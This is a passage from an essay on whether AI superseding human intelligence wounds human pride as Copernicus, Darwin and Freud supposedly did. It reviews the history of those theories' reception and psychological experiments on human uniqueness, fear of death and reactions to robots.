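Freud tied the blow to general acceptance of the theory, and many people did accept it by the second half of the seventeenth century. A defender of Freud could therefore argue that Fontenelle's philosopher may have been laughing at people who really were hurt. But the centre had only recently become a place of honour, so they would have been hurt by losing a distinction their grandparents had not known they had. Acceptance has also been slow, and in a 1981 poll that Stoffel cites, 37% of respondents still thought it quite true that the sun goes round the Earth.

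### Minds above the human

The same cosmology ranked humans well below the top in intelligence, which is more relevant to AI than where it placed the Earth. Theologians arranged all creatures in a scale, the "great chain of being" in the title of Lovejoy's book, with humans in the middle as the link between matter and spirit. Above humans were nine orders of angels, described in the standard account as pure minds without bodies. Aquinas held that angels grasp at once what people have to work out step by step, and that the human intellect is the lowest kind.

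Angels also had some authority over human affairs. An order called princedoms watched over whole nations, and God preferred to act through such intermediaries. So for centuries educated Christians believed that humans were neither the cleverest beings in creation nor wholly in charge of their own history.

The official view in medieval Europe was that humans ranked below angels, and this was accepted as part of how things were. As far as the surviving texts show, few people found it humiliating, which counts against the idea that human beings naturally need to be first. Turing said that people like to believe humanity is superior to the rest of creation, but pride in being the cleverest may be fairly modern, and possible only after people stopped taking angels seriously.

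But medieval people had compensations for ranking below the angels. They believed that angels were on their side and spent much of their time looking after them, and that God had become a man, not an angel. They also didn't have to work alongside angels. Pico even claimed that the intelligences beyond this world had reason to envy the human condition, which suggests that he still wanted humans to rank first.

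### Darwin's readers

The reception of Darwin's theory supports Freud's claim better than the reception of Copernicus's does. In *Darwin and the General Reader* (1958), Alvar Ellegård surveyed what more than a hundred British periodicals printed about Darwin's theory between 1859 and 1872. He separated three questions that people often treated as one: whether species had evolved, whether natural selection explained it, and whether humans were included. Much of the press came to accept evolution in general. Natural selection won little support throughout the period, and many writers who accepted evolution for animals made an exception for humans, or at least for the human mind.

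Wounded pride would predict the exception for humans, but so would other concerns. Ellegård found writers who worried about the truth of Genesis, about losing the argument that living things must have had a designer, and about whether Darwin had any proof. The exception often rested on belief in the soul. If people had developed gradually from animals, it was hard to say when they had become immortal, or why they should answer for their sins.

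Samuel Wilberforce, the bishop of Oxford, combined all of this in an 1860 review. For most of it he argued like a naturalist, pointing out that nobody had seen one species turn into another and that the fossil record had gaps. Darwin privately called the review uncommonly clever and admitted that it picked out the most conjectural parts of his book. Near the end Wilberforce turned to humans and listed what the theory threatened, including reason, free will, the Fall and redemption. He also called the idea of a "brute origin" degrading, which is hard to read as anything but a concern about status. But soothing his pride would not have removed his theological objection, because his theology required the Fall.

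In 1864 the politician Benjamin Disraeli told an audience in Oxford that the question was whether man was an ape or an angel, and that he was on the side of the angels. People laughed at this, then and later, but it is revealing that he was content to group humans with beings above them and objected only to grouping them with animals below them.

Darwin himself blamed pride for resistance to his theory. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he wrote that people resisted his conclusion about human origins only because of prejudice and the arrogance that had led their ancestors to claim descent from demigods. But he ended the book by saying that man might be excused for feeling "some pride" at having risen to the top of the organic scale, though not by his own efforts, and could hope to rise further. Others embraced this idea. The Scottish evangelist Henry Drummond called his book on evolution *The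 Ascent of Man* (1894), and the historian Peter Bowler has argued that most Victorians accepted evolution as a story of progress leading up to themselves and paid little attention to the branching, undirected process Darwin had described.

Many supposed victims of the biological blow took it as a compliment, much as du Bois-Reymond described. This does not count heavily against the pride explanation, because people who redraw evolution's branching tree as a ladder with themselves at the top presumably care about being there. They accepted Darwin's theory on the condition that they stayed first, and they would no longer be first if a machine were more intelligent than they are.

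### Freud's reviewers

Freud himself gave the account of how people received psychoanalysis, the third wound. He remembered years of isolation in which his profession either ignored him or was indignant. Henri Ellenberger, in *The Discovery of the Unconscious* (1970), and Frank Sulloway, in *Freud, Biologist of the Mind* (1979), compared these memories with the documents and concluded that much of the story was legend.

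Freud's 1886 talk to the Viennese Society of Physicians is a good example. He had just returned from Paris and spoke about hysteria in men. He later recalled that the talk was badly received, and that an old surgeon protested that men could not be hysterical because the word comes from the Greek for womb. Ellenberger checked reports from the time and found that the leading speakers had objected that they already knew about male hysteria and that Freud had told them little that was new. Those objections don't suggest that they were resisting a painful truth.

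Freud also believed that the journals had ignored *The Interpretation of Dreams*, the 1899 book that first set out his theory of the unconscious at length. The book sold slowly, but Sulloway, drawing on earlier work by Ilse Bry and Alfred Rifkin, counted at least eleven reviews, many of them favourable. The general idea of an unconscious mind was not shocking, since Eduard von Hartmann's *Philosophy of the Unconscious* had been a popular success thirty years earlier.

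Real hostility came later, in the years before the First World War, when Freud had a movement. In 1910 the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche described psychoanalysis as a psychic epidemic among doctors. He and others complained that its adherents behaved like a sect and treated disagreement as a symptom. Some critics were disgusted by what Freud said about sex. According to Ernest Jones, Freud's friend and biographer, a professor at a meeting in Hamburg that year banged on the table and said that the subject was a matter for the police. But someone can be scandalized by theories about the sexual wishes of children without caring whether the ego is master in its own house, and it was the claim that the ego is not master that was supposed to wound human pride.

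Favourable reviews do not show that Freud's ideas left readers' pride unhurt. He expected the hurt to begin when readers applied the ideas to themselves, and a reviewer may praise a book on dreams without doing so.

### Predicting a fourth wound

The three wounds form a much weaker pattern than they seem to. People who add AI to the list usually argue that science has wounded human pride three times, that people resisted each time, and that it is now happening again. But the Copernican case depends largely on reading later values into an earlier age, and the best witness in the Freudian case is Freud, who proposed the theory. Only the Darwinian case shows many people resisting a conclusion about humans that they were willing to accept about other animals, and there pride is hard to separate from religion.

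Even three good cases would be weak evidence, because Freud chose them for having hurt people's pride. Anyone testing the pattern would also need to count discoveries that made humanity look less special but upset few people. One possible example is astronomers' finding in the 1920s that the Milky Way is one galaxy among many, though we would need to know how many people it upset.

None of this shows that people feel no wound now. A bishop's reaction to Darwin in 1860 is poor evidence of how a programmer feels about AI in 2026. The programmer has probably heard since childhood that Copernicus dethroned humanity, and people who believe that false story can learn to experience the next discovery as a defeat. The historical record also comes mainly from men who wrote books and reviews, so other people could have been distressed by the idea of a moving Earth and left no record of their distress.

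Whether moving the Earth was a promotion or a demotion depended on which places in the cosmos a person valued, not on the astronomy alone. Likewise, whether people feel demoted by a machine that outthinks them should depend on what they value. Someone who believes that human worth lies in having a soul, or in being loved, need not feel lowered by it. It should hurt most where people have based their dignity on intelligence, as Stoffel thinks the heirs of Copernicus did once they could no longer be proud of their place in the cosmos.

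## Whether being outthought by machines is a different kind of loss

People who see AI as a fourth wound to human pride often expect humanity to recover from it, as it did from the first three. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, call AI the fourth "decentering" of humanity, after those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. They think people may resist strongly at first but will eventually accept this change as part of a more mature view of the world. Even if the history behind this forecast were sounder, it would be a good guide only if losing first place in intelligence is the same kind of loss as losing our place at the centre of the universe.

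There are five reasons to doubt that being outthought by machines is the same kind of loss as learning from Copernicus that the Earth isn't at the centre of the universe. AI can act, which a theory can't. It threatens the pride in intellect that consoled people for the earlier loss. People made it themselves. They can still slow it down, shape it or refuse it. And refusing to let AI make decisions isn't a factual mistake, whereas rejecting Copernicus today is.

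### An agent instead of a theory

Copernicus, Darwin and Freud changed what people believed about themselves but not what they could do. Cambria and colleagues call these wounds "primarily epistemic", meaning that they concerned beliefs, and add that AI also has practical consequences. It changes who sets goals, who checks results and who defers to whom. They suggest measuring these changes, for instance by how often people rely on an AI when they are unsure. Heliocentrism could not have been studied this way, because it did not lead people to hand over decisions.

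The contrast is imperfect, since new theories did shift power. Churchmen lost some authority to astronomers and biologists, and psychoanalysts gained the authority to tell patients what they really wanted. But when someone lost power this way, another person gained it, which need not happen if AI systems took over.

An AI agent, unlike a theory about the sky, can harm or rule people, so they have reasons to object that have nothing to do with pride. AI may also wound their pride more than the earlier discoveries did. Cambria and colleagues point out that those discoveries took study to absorb, whereas people now meet AI whenever a phone finishes a sentence for them.

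### Pride in intellect

Stoffel, who explained how the centre of the universe came to seem a place of honour, also concludes that people are so fond of the story of losing it because the story flatters their pride under the guise of humiliating it. In the cheerful version, the ancients had a dignity that someone else had given them by putting them in a special place. The moderns lost that dignity but earned a better one through the courage and intelligence it took to see through appearances and work out that they were not at the centre.

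AI spoils this consolation. A man who has lost first place in intelligence can't make up for it by reflecting on how intelligent it was of him to notice. This may be the best reason to think that pride matters more now than it did in 1543. Historians can be right that Copernicus hurt few people's pride, and AI could still hurt a great many, because in the meantime people had moved their pride to their intellect. (Stoffel's evidence mostly concerns the writers who told the story, though. Plenty of people are prouder of their children or their football club.)

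Cambria and colleagues argue that dignity need not depend on cognitive supremacy. They would base it on the capacity to interpret oneself, on ethical responsiveness and on the courage to live without flattering illusions. That courage was part of what the moderns credited themselves with after Copernicus, which suggests that people can take pride in bearing almost any humiliation well. Ethical responsiveness is a less secure basis, because the same paper describes a hypothetical world in which AI reliably outperforms people in every cognitive domain, including ethical deliberation. In that world, being ethical could support someone's dignity only if it mattered even when others did it better.

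*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) raises a similar problem for thinking in general by asking why human intellectual participation should be preserved if no field remains in which only humans are competent. The question is hard for people whose reason for taking part was that nobody else could, but few individuals were ever in that position. Most people who enjoy solving problems have always known that somebody else could solve them faster.

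### A rival that people made

People made AI, unlike the sun or the apes. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes it as a natural evolution of the tools that people have always made for creating, organizing and spreading ideas. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika emphasize in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* that language models are also trained on the collective output of large numbers of people. Humanity could therefore be proud of AI, as the old surgeon is proud of the pupils who have overtaken her.

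But the people who suffer the loss may get little of the credit for AI. A translator whose work went into the training data without her permission has helped to build her own replacement, and she may not find that comforting. Anders thought that people's own products could make them ashamed. Pride in AI also wouldn't settle who should be in charge, since parents can be proud of a daughter without giving her control of their affairs.

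I think the human origin of AI matters more for another reason, which is that it gives people somebody to blame.

Copernicus was not responsible for the earth's motion, so it made little sense to blame him for it. But particular companies decide to build AI and put it into people's phones and offices. Klowden and Tao observe that people who have a technology imposed on them feel a loss of control, and that their first instinct is to reject all of it, including the parts that would help them. They are reacting to how other humans have treated them, and they might react the same way to a technology with little intelligence, much as many people have to parking apps.

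### Whether there is a single rank to lose

Klowden and Tao think people should respond to AI by accepting that human and artificial intelligence belong to the same category and differ in many respects. They compare this to a change in astronomy. Astronomers eventually stopped arguing about which body deserved to be at the centre of the universe, because it doesn't have one. People once put human intelligence at the centre of the cognitive universe, and now they are discovering, or creating, other "planets" of intelligence. If the cognitive universe has no centre either, people haven't lost that position to AI.

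Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, both executives at Google, also compare the old view of intelligence to geocentrism. They suggest that the hardest thing to accept may be how commonplace nonhuman intelligence is. They add that human intelligence was never really a property of individuals. Few city dwellers could survive alone in the woods, and people depend on a division of mental labour that makes humanity far more intelligent than any member of it. For example, they cite Humanity's Last Exam, an AI test whose questions came from nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 fields, and suspect that the median human score would be close to zero.

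"The cleverest agent" is ambiguous. If it means the cleverest individual, nearly everybody already falls short. If groups count as agents, states and firms already outdo every individual. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner, which no single person can do, and its passengers don't feel humiliated. Perhaps this is because the manufacturer consists of people, so humans still get the credit. But if the firm replaced its engineers with AI systems one at a time, and the aircraft stayed just as good, it is hard to say which replacement should first hurt the passengers' pride.

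However, people object to being ruled by states and firms even when those organizations know much more than they do. A citizen can resent a ministry's power over him without minding that its ten thousand experts can outthink him. If an AI provoked the same resentment, we could explain it without a special theory about the pride of our species.

One weakness of the comparison with planets is that planets can still be ranked by mass, even though none of them is the centre. Jupiter is about 300 times as heavy as the Earth. Likewise, AI could be better than people at everything they care about even if there is no single scale of intelligence. An athlete who loses all ten events of a decathlon to the same rival doesn't need to add up the points to know who did better. So the idea that intelligence comes in many kinds protects people's pride only while humans are still ahead in some of them.

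### The position in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

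In the same month, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An earlier round in October used 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the best models averaged 65%.

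AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fall short of what Epoch expects of its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give part of the explanation in *We tried to automate Epoch*. AI benchmarks, they point out, often stick to tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them, as schools teach to a test. Formal proofs are among the easiest things to grade because a computer can check them, whereas articles need a reader with judgment.

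Even within mathematics, finding a proof and explaining it are separate achievements. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks of the Lean proof, found no errors, and posted a 265-page guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November still lacked full, readable proofs of thirteen steps, so mathematicians could be certain that the hypothesis was true before they could follow why.

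AI systems can't be ranked against each other on a single scale either. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Mollick (2026) calls this unevenness "jagged" in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He judges the newest models to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still well behind them in important areas.

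All this supports the view that there is more than one kind of rank, but it would be unwise to base much pride on it. Epoch's tasks come from one small organization, and 65% is not a low score. Klowden and Tao warn against defending human specialness with a shrinking list of things AI can't yet do. They compare this to the "god of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science hasn't yet explained.

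The unevenness suggests a way to test the pride explanation. If people mind losing the particular abilities they are proud of, mathematicians should have been more hurt than graphic designers in November. If that hurt also makes people want human authorship, mathematicians' support for it should have grown more than designers' support. Fear of harm and dislike of being ruled give no obvious reason to expect such a difference.

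### Denying a fact and refusing a transfer

People can still affect what happens with AI, whereas they had no say in whether the earth moved. Klowden and Tao see no practical way to undo the technology, and they expect that strict regulation would now mostly shut down the better uses. But they also write that society has "decidedly not yet reached a tipping point" beyond which it can't escape the technology's serious harms. These claims are compatible because people can decide what to use a technology for even if they can't uninvent it.

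This applies more to authorship than to rank. Humanity could keep first rank only if every capable developer stopped, and Klowden and Tao describe competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which each party adopts AI because the others might. A court or parliament can keep authorship by declining to hand over its own decisions, although competition would put pressure on it too. Bratton's comparison with the stages of grief overlooks this possibility. A legislature that bargains over AI may get something, unlike a patient bargaining over a terminal illness.

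Because people can refuse, they can also do so without being wrong about any fact. The case for a handover needs two premises:

1. An AI would make better decisions than people.
2. Whoever would make better decisions should make them.

Someone who insists that machines can't think is rejecting the claim about ability, and evidence can show that they are mistaken, as it can for someone who denies that the earth moves. Dean Ball didn't dispute what AI will be able to do. He rejected the claim about who should decide, and benchmark results can't refute that position.

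Cambria and colleagues conflate different reactions to AI. They say that denial, which treats AI as a mere tool, and "catastrophic projection", which imagines it as a rival super-agent, both protect the image of humans as the unchallenged centre. But someone who fears a rival super-agent has already conceded that humans may not stay the cleverest, so it is hard to see how this fear protects the belief that they are. If both low and high estimates of AI count as defences, few estimates do not. Hinton has warned for years that AI might take control from people, and attributing this to narcissism would be uncharitable.

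Klowden and Tao point out that people can accept that the Earth is one planet among many and still care more about it than about the others. They accept that AI may come to match or exceed experts in every practical respect, but warn that if people gave up thinking and delegated civilization to AI, they might become unable to monitor, control or even understand it. Their position shows that people can accept a loss of rank and still worry about losing authorship, which the pride explanation gives us little reason to expect. Their analogy doesn't fully justify human authorship, though, since an AI could also put the Earth's interests first.

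Refusing AI can be blameworthy even when the refusal contradicts no fact. If a hospital turns down a better diagnostic system because of its doctors' pride, patients may die. So pride can explain a choice as easily as it can explain a false belief.

Resistance to AI authority is weaker evidence of a hidden motive than denial of a scientific finding is. If someone still denies that the earth moves after seeing good evidence, the evidence can't explain the belief, so it is reasonable to look for another motive. Someone who accepts that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis but votes against letting it run the central bank has made no comparable mistake, so anyone who attributes the vote to wounded pride needs separate evidence of that pride.

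## Experiments on fear of death and the defence of human uniqueness

Terror management theory, which psychologists have tested in several hundred experiments, holds that people control their fear of death partly by believing that humans are more than animals. If so, this would explain why people care so much about being special, and they would find it hard to give up pride in the species because it protects them from that fear. Very few of the experiments involve machines, though, and the theory's main finding has held up poorly in recent tests.

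### From Ernest Becker to the laboratory

The theory comes from the cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker. His book *The Denial of Death* (1973) won a Pulitzer Prize, but academics mostly dismissed his work as untestable or speculative. Three social psychologists who first read him in 1980 disagreed. They describe their version of his theory in *Tales from the Crypt* (Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski, 1998).

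Like every other animal, people are driven to stay alive, but they also know that they will eventually die. The three psychologists think this knowledge would leave people helpless with terror if culture didn't protect them. A culture provides a worldview, meaning shared beliefs about where the world came from, how to live and what happens after death. It may promise literal immortality in heaven, or symbolic immortality through a fortune or a great work that outlasts its maker.

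On this account, self-esteem is the sense of living up to the worldview's standards, whether by winning an Olympic medal or growing large pumpkins. Small children learn that good behaviour keeps their parents affectionate, so they associate being good with being safe. They keep this association even after they realize their parents can't save them from dying.

Nobody can prove a worldview, so people rely on others to share it. They may feel threatened by someone with quite different beliefs, and respond by looking down on him, trying to convert him or, occasionally, adopting his beliefs. The theory's main prediction is that if a worldview protects people from the fear of death, they should defend it more strongly after being reminded of death. Psychologists call this reminder mortality salience.

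### The experiments on animals

Becker thought that acknowledging we are animals makes us aware that we will die and decay. *I am not an animal* (Goldenberg, Pyszczynski and colleagues, 2001) tested whether reminders of death make people want more distance from animals. In the first study, people who had thought about death reported more disgust at animals and bodily products. A textbook chapter, *Disgust*, reproduces the results for seven kinds of disgusting thing, each rated from 1 to 9. The difference was statistically significant only for animals and bodily products, and nearly so for food. It was not significant for sex, which the theory also treats as an uncomfortable reminder of our animal nature.

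Their second study used the standard procedure. *Are we truly special and unique?* (Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues, 2019), which repeated the procedure, describes it step by step. The experimenter announces two short studies. The first looks like a personality assessment, with questionnaires about self-esteem, neuroticism and the body. Half the participants then describe the emotions they feel when they think about their own death, and write down what they think will happen to them as they die and once they are dead. The others answer similar questions about dental pain. Because dental pain is also unpleasant, a difference between the groups is unlikely to come merely from thinking about something unpleasant.

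Next, everyone fills in a mood questionnaire, which also creates a delay. The delay matters because, according to the theory, people first deal with conscious thoughts of death directly, for instance by telling themselves that their grandmother lived to be 90. They start defending their worldview only once they have stopped consciously thinking about death.

In what is presented as a second study, participants read an essay, apparently by a student, arguing that humans differ from other animals. They answer six questions on a nine-point scale, including how much they would like the author, how intelligent the author seems and how far they agree. The average of the six answers measures how strongly they defend human uniqueness.

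In the original experiment, the people who had written about death rated the essay about 1.3 points higher than the dental-pain group, whose average was 5.8. They also preferred it to an essay emphasizing similarities between humans and animals, while the dental-pain group showed no such preference. The effect size, d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, was 1.13. That is very large for social psychology, but it came from only 20 people, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 2.07.

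Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues gave the uniqueness essay to 128 psychology students in Barcelona and found almost no difference between the death group, which averaged 5.84, and the dental-pain group, which averaged 5.67 (d = 0.09). This result was about 20 times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was about as large as in the original study. Once they allowed for smaller effects, the ratio fell to 2.6, so the experiment is much better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

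Reviewers suggested that Spaniards might fear death less than Americans or care less about being unique. But the ratings in Barcelona were almost identical to those of the original dental-pain group, so the essay seems to have appealed equally to both groups. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a database of repeated experiments, lists one replication of Goldenberg and colleagues' paper and classes it as a failure.

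*When sex doesn't sell to men* cites other experiments in which thoughts of death reduced belief that humans evolved from other animals, or strengthened people's belief that their own group is distinct from animals. But people may like hearing that humans are unique simply because it is flattering, whether or not they fear death. In an experiment in *Death and beauty*, 165 people gave an essay on human uniqueness an average rating of 4.81, against 3.86 for one on similarity to animals.

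### From animals to machines

The argument about AI extends this reasoning. If people control their fear of death by thinking of humans as special because of their reason, language and art, then machines that reason, talk and paint should threaten them. People would then defend themselves by belittling what machines do, and perhaps by insisting that humans stay in charge. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports that people belittle AI art, though its participants were not reminded of death.

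However, machines lack the feature that was supposed to make animals threatening. *A Body of Terror* (Goldenberg, 2012) argues that people are troubled by reminders that they are flesh-and-blood creatures, because such creatures die. A chatbot doesn't bleed, excrete or grow old. If it raises the fear of death, it must do so indirectly, by weakening the belief in human specialness that was keeping the fear away. The threat would then be more like the one posed by foreigners with a different religion than the one posed by animals.

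The theory can also support the opposite prediction. In an edited version of their paper, published by the advocacy site Earth in Transition as *I Am Not an Animal!*, Goldenberg and colleagues suggest that where people believe animals have immortal souls, they are happier to count themselves among the animals. By the same logic, people might find it comforting to resemble something that doesn't die. A person who expects AI to carry on human culture after their death might find in it the symbolic immortality that Becker described, and welcome AI authorship for that reason.

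### The few tests with robots

Few experiments have tested the machine version directly, and most of those concern what robots look like. In the best known, *Androids as an Experimental Apparatus* (2005), MacDorman tested whether very humanlike robots seem eerie because they remind people of death. Of his 63 online participants, 31 saw a photograph of a switched-off android, separated from its base, with its eyes sunken and turned upwards. The other 32 saw a young woman. After some neutral pictures and memory questions, all participants judged two politicians and two foreign students. One student praised the participant's country and the other criticized it.

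The android group chose the student who praised their country by 22 votes to 9, while the comparison group split 16 to 16. No single question gave a reliable result, but the combined score was statistically significant. Participants also completed word puzzles such as COFF--, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". The android group produced more death-related words on average (1.75 against 1.23), but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

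When MacDorman interviewed participants afterwards, one said the android looked dead, and her children said the same. Another said it "never has been alive, so it cannot be dead." The photograph looks enough like a corpse to explain the first reaction without a theory about human uniqueness. Nothing in the experiment suggested that the android could think.

Koschate, Potter and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Uncanny Valley*, found a much clearer link between robots and thoughts of death. They showed each of 95 people a photograph of one of three robots and counted how many of six word fragments the person completed with a death-related word. The average was 3.97 for Jules, a robot head with artificial skin and hair. It was 1.94 for ASIMO, which has a helmet and visor instead of a face, and 1.00 for the cartoonish Pepper. If only similarity to humans mattered, Pepper should have scored between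 the other two.

In a later experiment, 44 people told the robot Jules about someone's success and someone's failure. For half of them, Jules looked happy or sad to match the story, and for the rest it only blinked. The people who saw it show emotion produced 0.95 death-related words on average, against 4.27 for the others. This is awkward for the argument about AI, because people consider expressing emotion one of the most human traits, yet a robot that did it brought death to mind less often. However, participants didn't rate the expressive robot as more humanlike, so they may not have felt that it was encroaching on anything. The effect is also suspiciously large, with a d of 4.12, about twice that of the height difference between men and women. Other laboratories should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

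Experiments that bear more directly on trust in machines don't show people turning against them. In a study of 196 people's attitudes to autonomous robot surgeons, a reminder of death made participants more willing to accept surgery from the less humanlike robot, and no less willing to accept it from the more humanlike one. Perhaps people simply want a surgeon when they are thinking about dying. *Anthropomorphic Design in Mortality Salience Situations* argues that reminders of death make humanlike products more appealing by giving people a sense of control and belonging, but another pair of experiments found no effect on preference for such products. Among elderly people in care, a video of a caregiving robot that didn't look human prompted no more thoughts of death than a video of a human caregiver.

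### Whether reminders of death do anything

In 2010, Burke and colleagues combined 277 mortality-salience studies and found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and the defence, with no sign that unsuccessful studies were missing. This equals a d of about 0.75, a large effect for a writing task that takes a few minutes.

Later analysts did find signs of publication bias. The results of small studies vary widely by chance, so if the true effect is modest, some should find that reminders of death weaken people's defences. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, points out that hardly any did. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues reanalysed Burke's data and found that a great many results fell just past the threshold for statistical significance, as one would expect if researchers published their significant results and left out the rest. Correcting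 for this reduced the estimated correlation to 0.22. They add that bias isn't the only possible cause of the pattern, and that a real effect may remain.

The largest new test was *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Cook and colleagues. It repeated a 1994 experiment in which Americans who had thought about death showed a stronger preference for praise of their country over criticism. According to the Center for Open Science, the organizers compared a protocol that the original authors had helped to design with ones that non-specialists designed themselves, because defenders of a finding often blame failed replications on the replicators' lack of skill. Across 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants, the overall effect was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Neither version reproduced the original result, so the original authors' help made no visible difference.

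The table puts these results on one scale. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen person from the death group shows a stronger defence than one from the comparison group, assuming scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Evidence | Size | d | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldenberg and colleagues, uniqueness essay | 20 people | 1.13 | 79% |
| Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues, same essay | 128 people | 0.09 | 53% |
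| Burke and colleagues, published studies | 277 studies | 0.75 | 70% |
| The same studies, corrected for bias | 277 studies | 0.45 | 63% |
| Klein and colleagues, praise of one's country | 2,220 people | 0.07 | 52% |

Pyszczynski and two colleagues replied to *Many Labs 4* in 2020. They objected that the organizers had included laboratories with fewer participants than the planned minimum. When they applied that minimum and looked only at laboratories using the expert protocol, they found the predicted effect. The objection is fair, since small, hurried samples can hide a real effect. To see how much the result depended on such choices, Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) analysed the data in many ways in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, varying which laboratories they included and what they assumed in advance. According to a summary on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, most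 of the analyses gave evidence against the effect.

A psychologist who has argued with the terror management theorists for over thirty years says his own laboratory has found the effect more than a dozen times, so he accepts that it exists but disputes their interpretation. His testimony deserves some weight, although other teams have failed to find the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two failed attempts to increase patriotism, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States, and *Not so terrifying after all?* reports further failures.

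Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested one part of the theory with 3,447 participants across 22 laboratories and found that writing about death does bring death-related words to mind. The weaker part of the theory is therefore probably the claim that thinking about death leads people to defend their worldview. Participants also had more thoughts of death immediately after writing than after a delay, which fits poorly with a procedure that depends on a delay.

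### What an experiment on AI would have to show

This research can explain resistance to AI authorship only if reminders of death increase people's attachment to human uniqueness, capable machines threaten that attachment, and the threat makes people want humans in charge. The evidence for the first claim comes from small studies, one of which failed its only recorded replication. The robot experiments provide little evidence on the second, and none of them measured people's views on who should decide the course of civilization.

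"Uniqueness" also covers two beliefs, that humans differ from other animals and that they have a higher status. *To Protect or to Kill?* measured these beliefs separately. An experiment on the pride explanation would have to measure both, then ask separately about AI authorship of the future.

An experiment on AI could borrow its design from *The Gift of Humanity* (Sharp, 2019), which found that white Canadians had more thoughts of death when they believed that others saw them as less than human. A researcher could have people read that AI now matches everything they thought was uniquely human, then count the death-related words they produce. The AI in the text would need to be convincingly harmless, because many people have heard that AI might kill everyone and could think of death for that reason alone. If thoughts of death still rose, and support for human authorship rose with them, that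 would be some evidence for the theory in the case of AI.

A negative result would count against Becker's account of why people value being special, but much less against the pride explanation, since losing first place can hurt someone who isn't thinking about death. Even if fear of death affects what people want from AI, it needn't make them favour human authorship. A man with an incurable disease may be willing to put an AI in charge of medicine, and perhaps of much else, if he thinks it would find a cure in time.

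## Experiments on how people react when machines seem to match them

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, offers a simpler explanation than fear of death for why people mind coming second. People treat the groups they belong to as part of who they are, so they want those groups to be distinct from others and to compare well with them. A group that compares badly can compete harder, deny its rival's ability, or change the standard of comparison. For example, members of a village choir that keeps losing to a neighboring choir can rehearse more, say that the winners can't really sing, or decide that a choir is for making friends.

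If people see AI as a rival group, wanting humans to stay in charge could be a way of competing, because governing brings status even to someone who isn't the cleverest. But experimenters have mostly studied two other responses, denial and changing what counts. They have also tended to measure distinctiveness threat, the sense that the line between one's own group and another is disappearing. This differs from losing rank, since a pocket calculator can beat everyone at arithmetic without seeming human.

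### Changing what counts

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that when AI passed a milestone, people liked to talk about what it still couldn't do. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*, describes how they studied this. They listed ten attributes they thought people share with AI, such as logic, language and memory, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as morality, a sense of humour and love. About 800 people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

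The people who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. Santoro and Monin ran five studies with 5,111 participants and found that merely mentioning advances in AI produced this effect. People who had read about AI rated attributes that AI shares, such as logic, just as essential as other participants did, although Santoro and Monin had expected them to rate these lower.

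Hurt pride may explain the higher ratings, but the article about AI may instead have brought a contrast to mind. Someone who has just read about Denmark will probably mention mountains when describing Norway, without feeling any rivalry with the Danes. The participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by them.

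*Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, published in BMC Psychology in 2025, reports three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. They seem to show that people see agency, the capacity to think and act, as less distinctively human when machines appear to have it. In the first experiment, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, 80 read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and 80 read nothing. All of them then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.20 among those who read about the Roomba and 5.01 among those who read nothing. The difference between the two reading groups was moderate (d = 0.59).

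The second experiment, with 350 people, added questions about distinctiveness threat, such as whether robots blur the boundary between humans and machines. People who had read about capable robots felt much more threatened in this way (d = 0.84), and those who felt more threatened tended to rate agency as less essential to humans. The third experiment was designed to change the threat directly. All 330 participants read about progress in robotics, but half read that robots' behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency and half read that it wasn't. The two groups differed greatly in how threatened they felt (d = 1.39) but only slightly in their ratings of agency (d of about 0.23). The texts also changed what participants believed about robots, so the results can't show that the threat alone changed the ratings.

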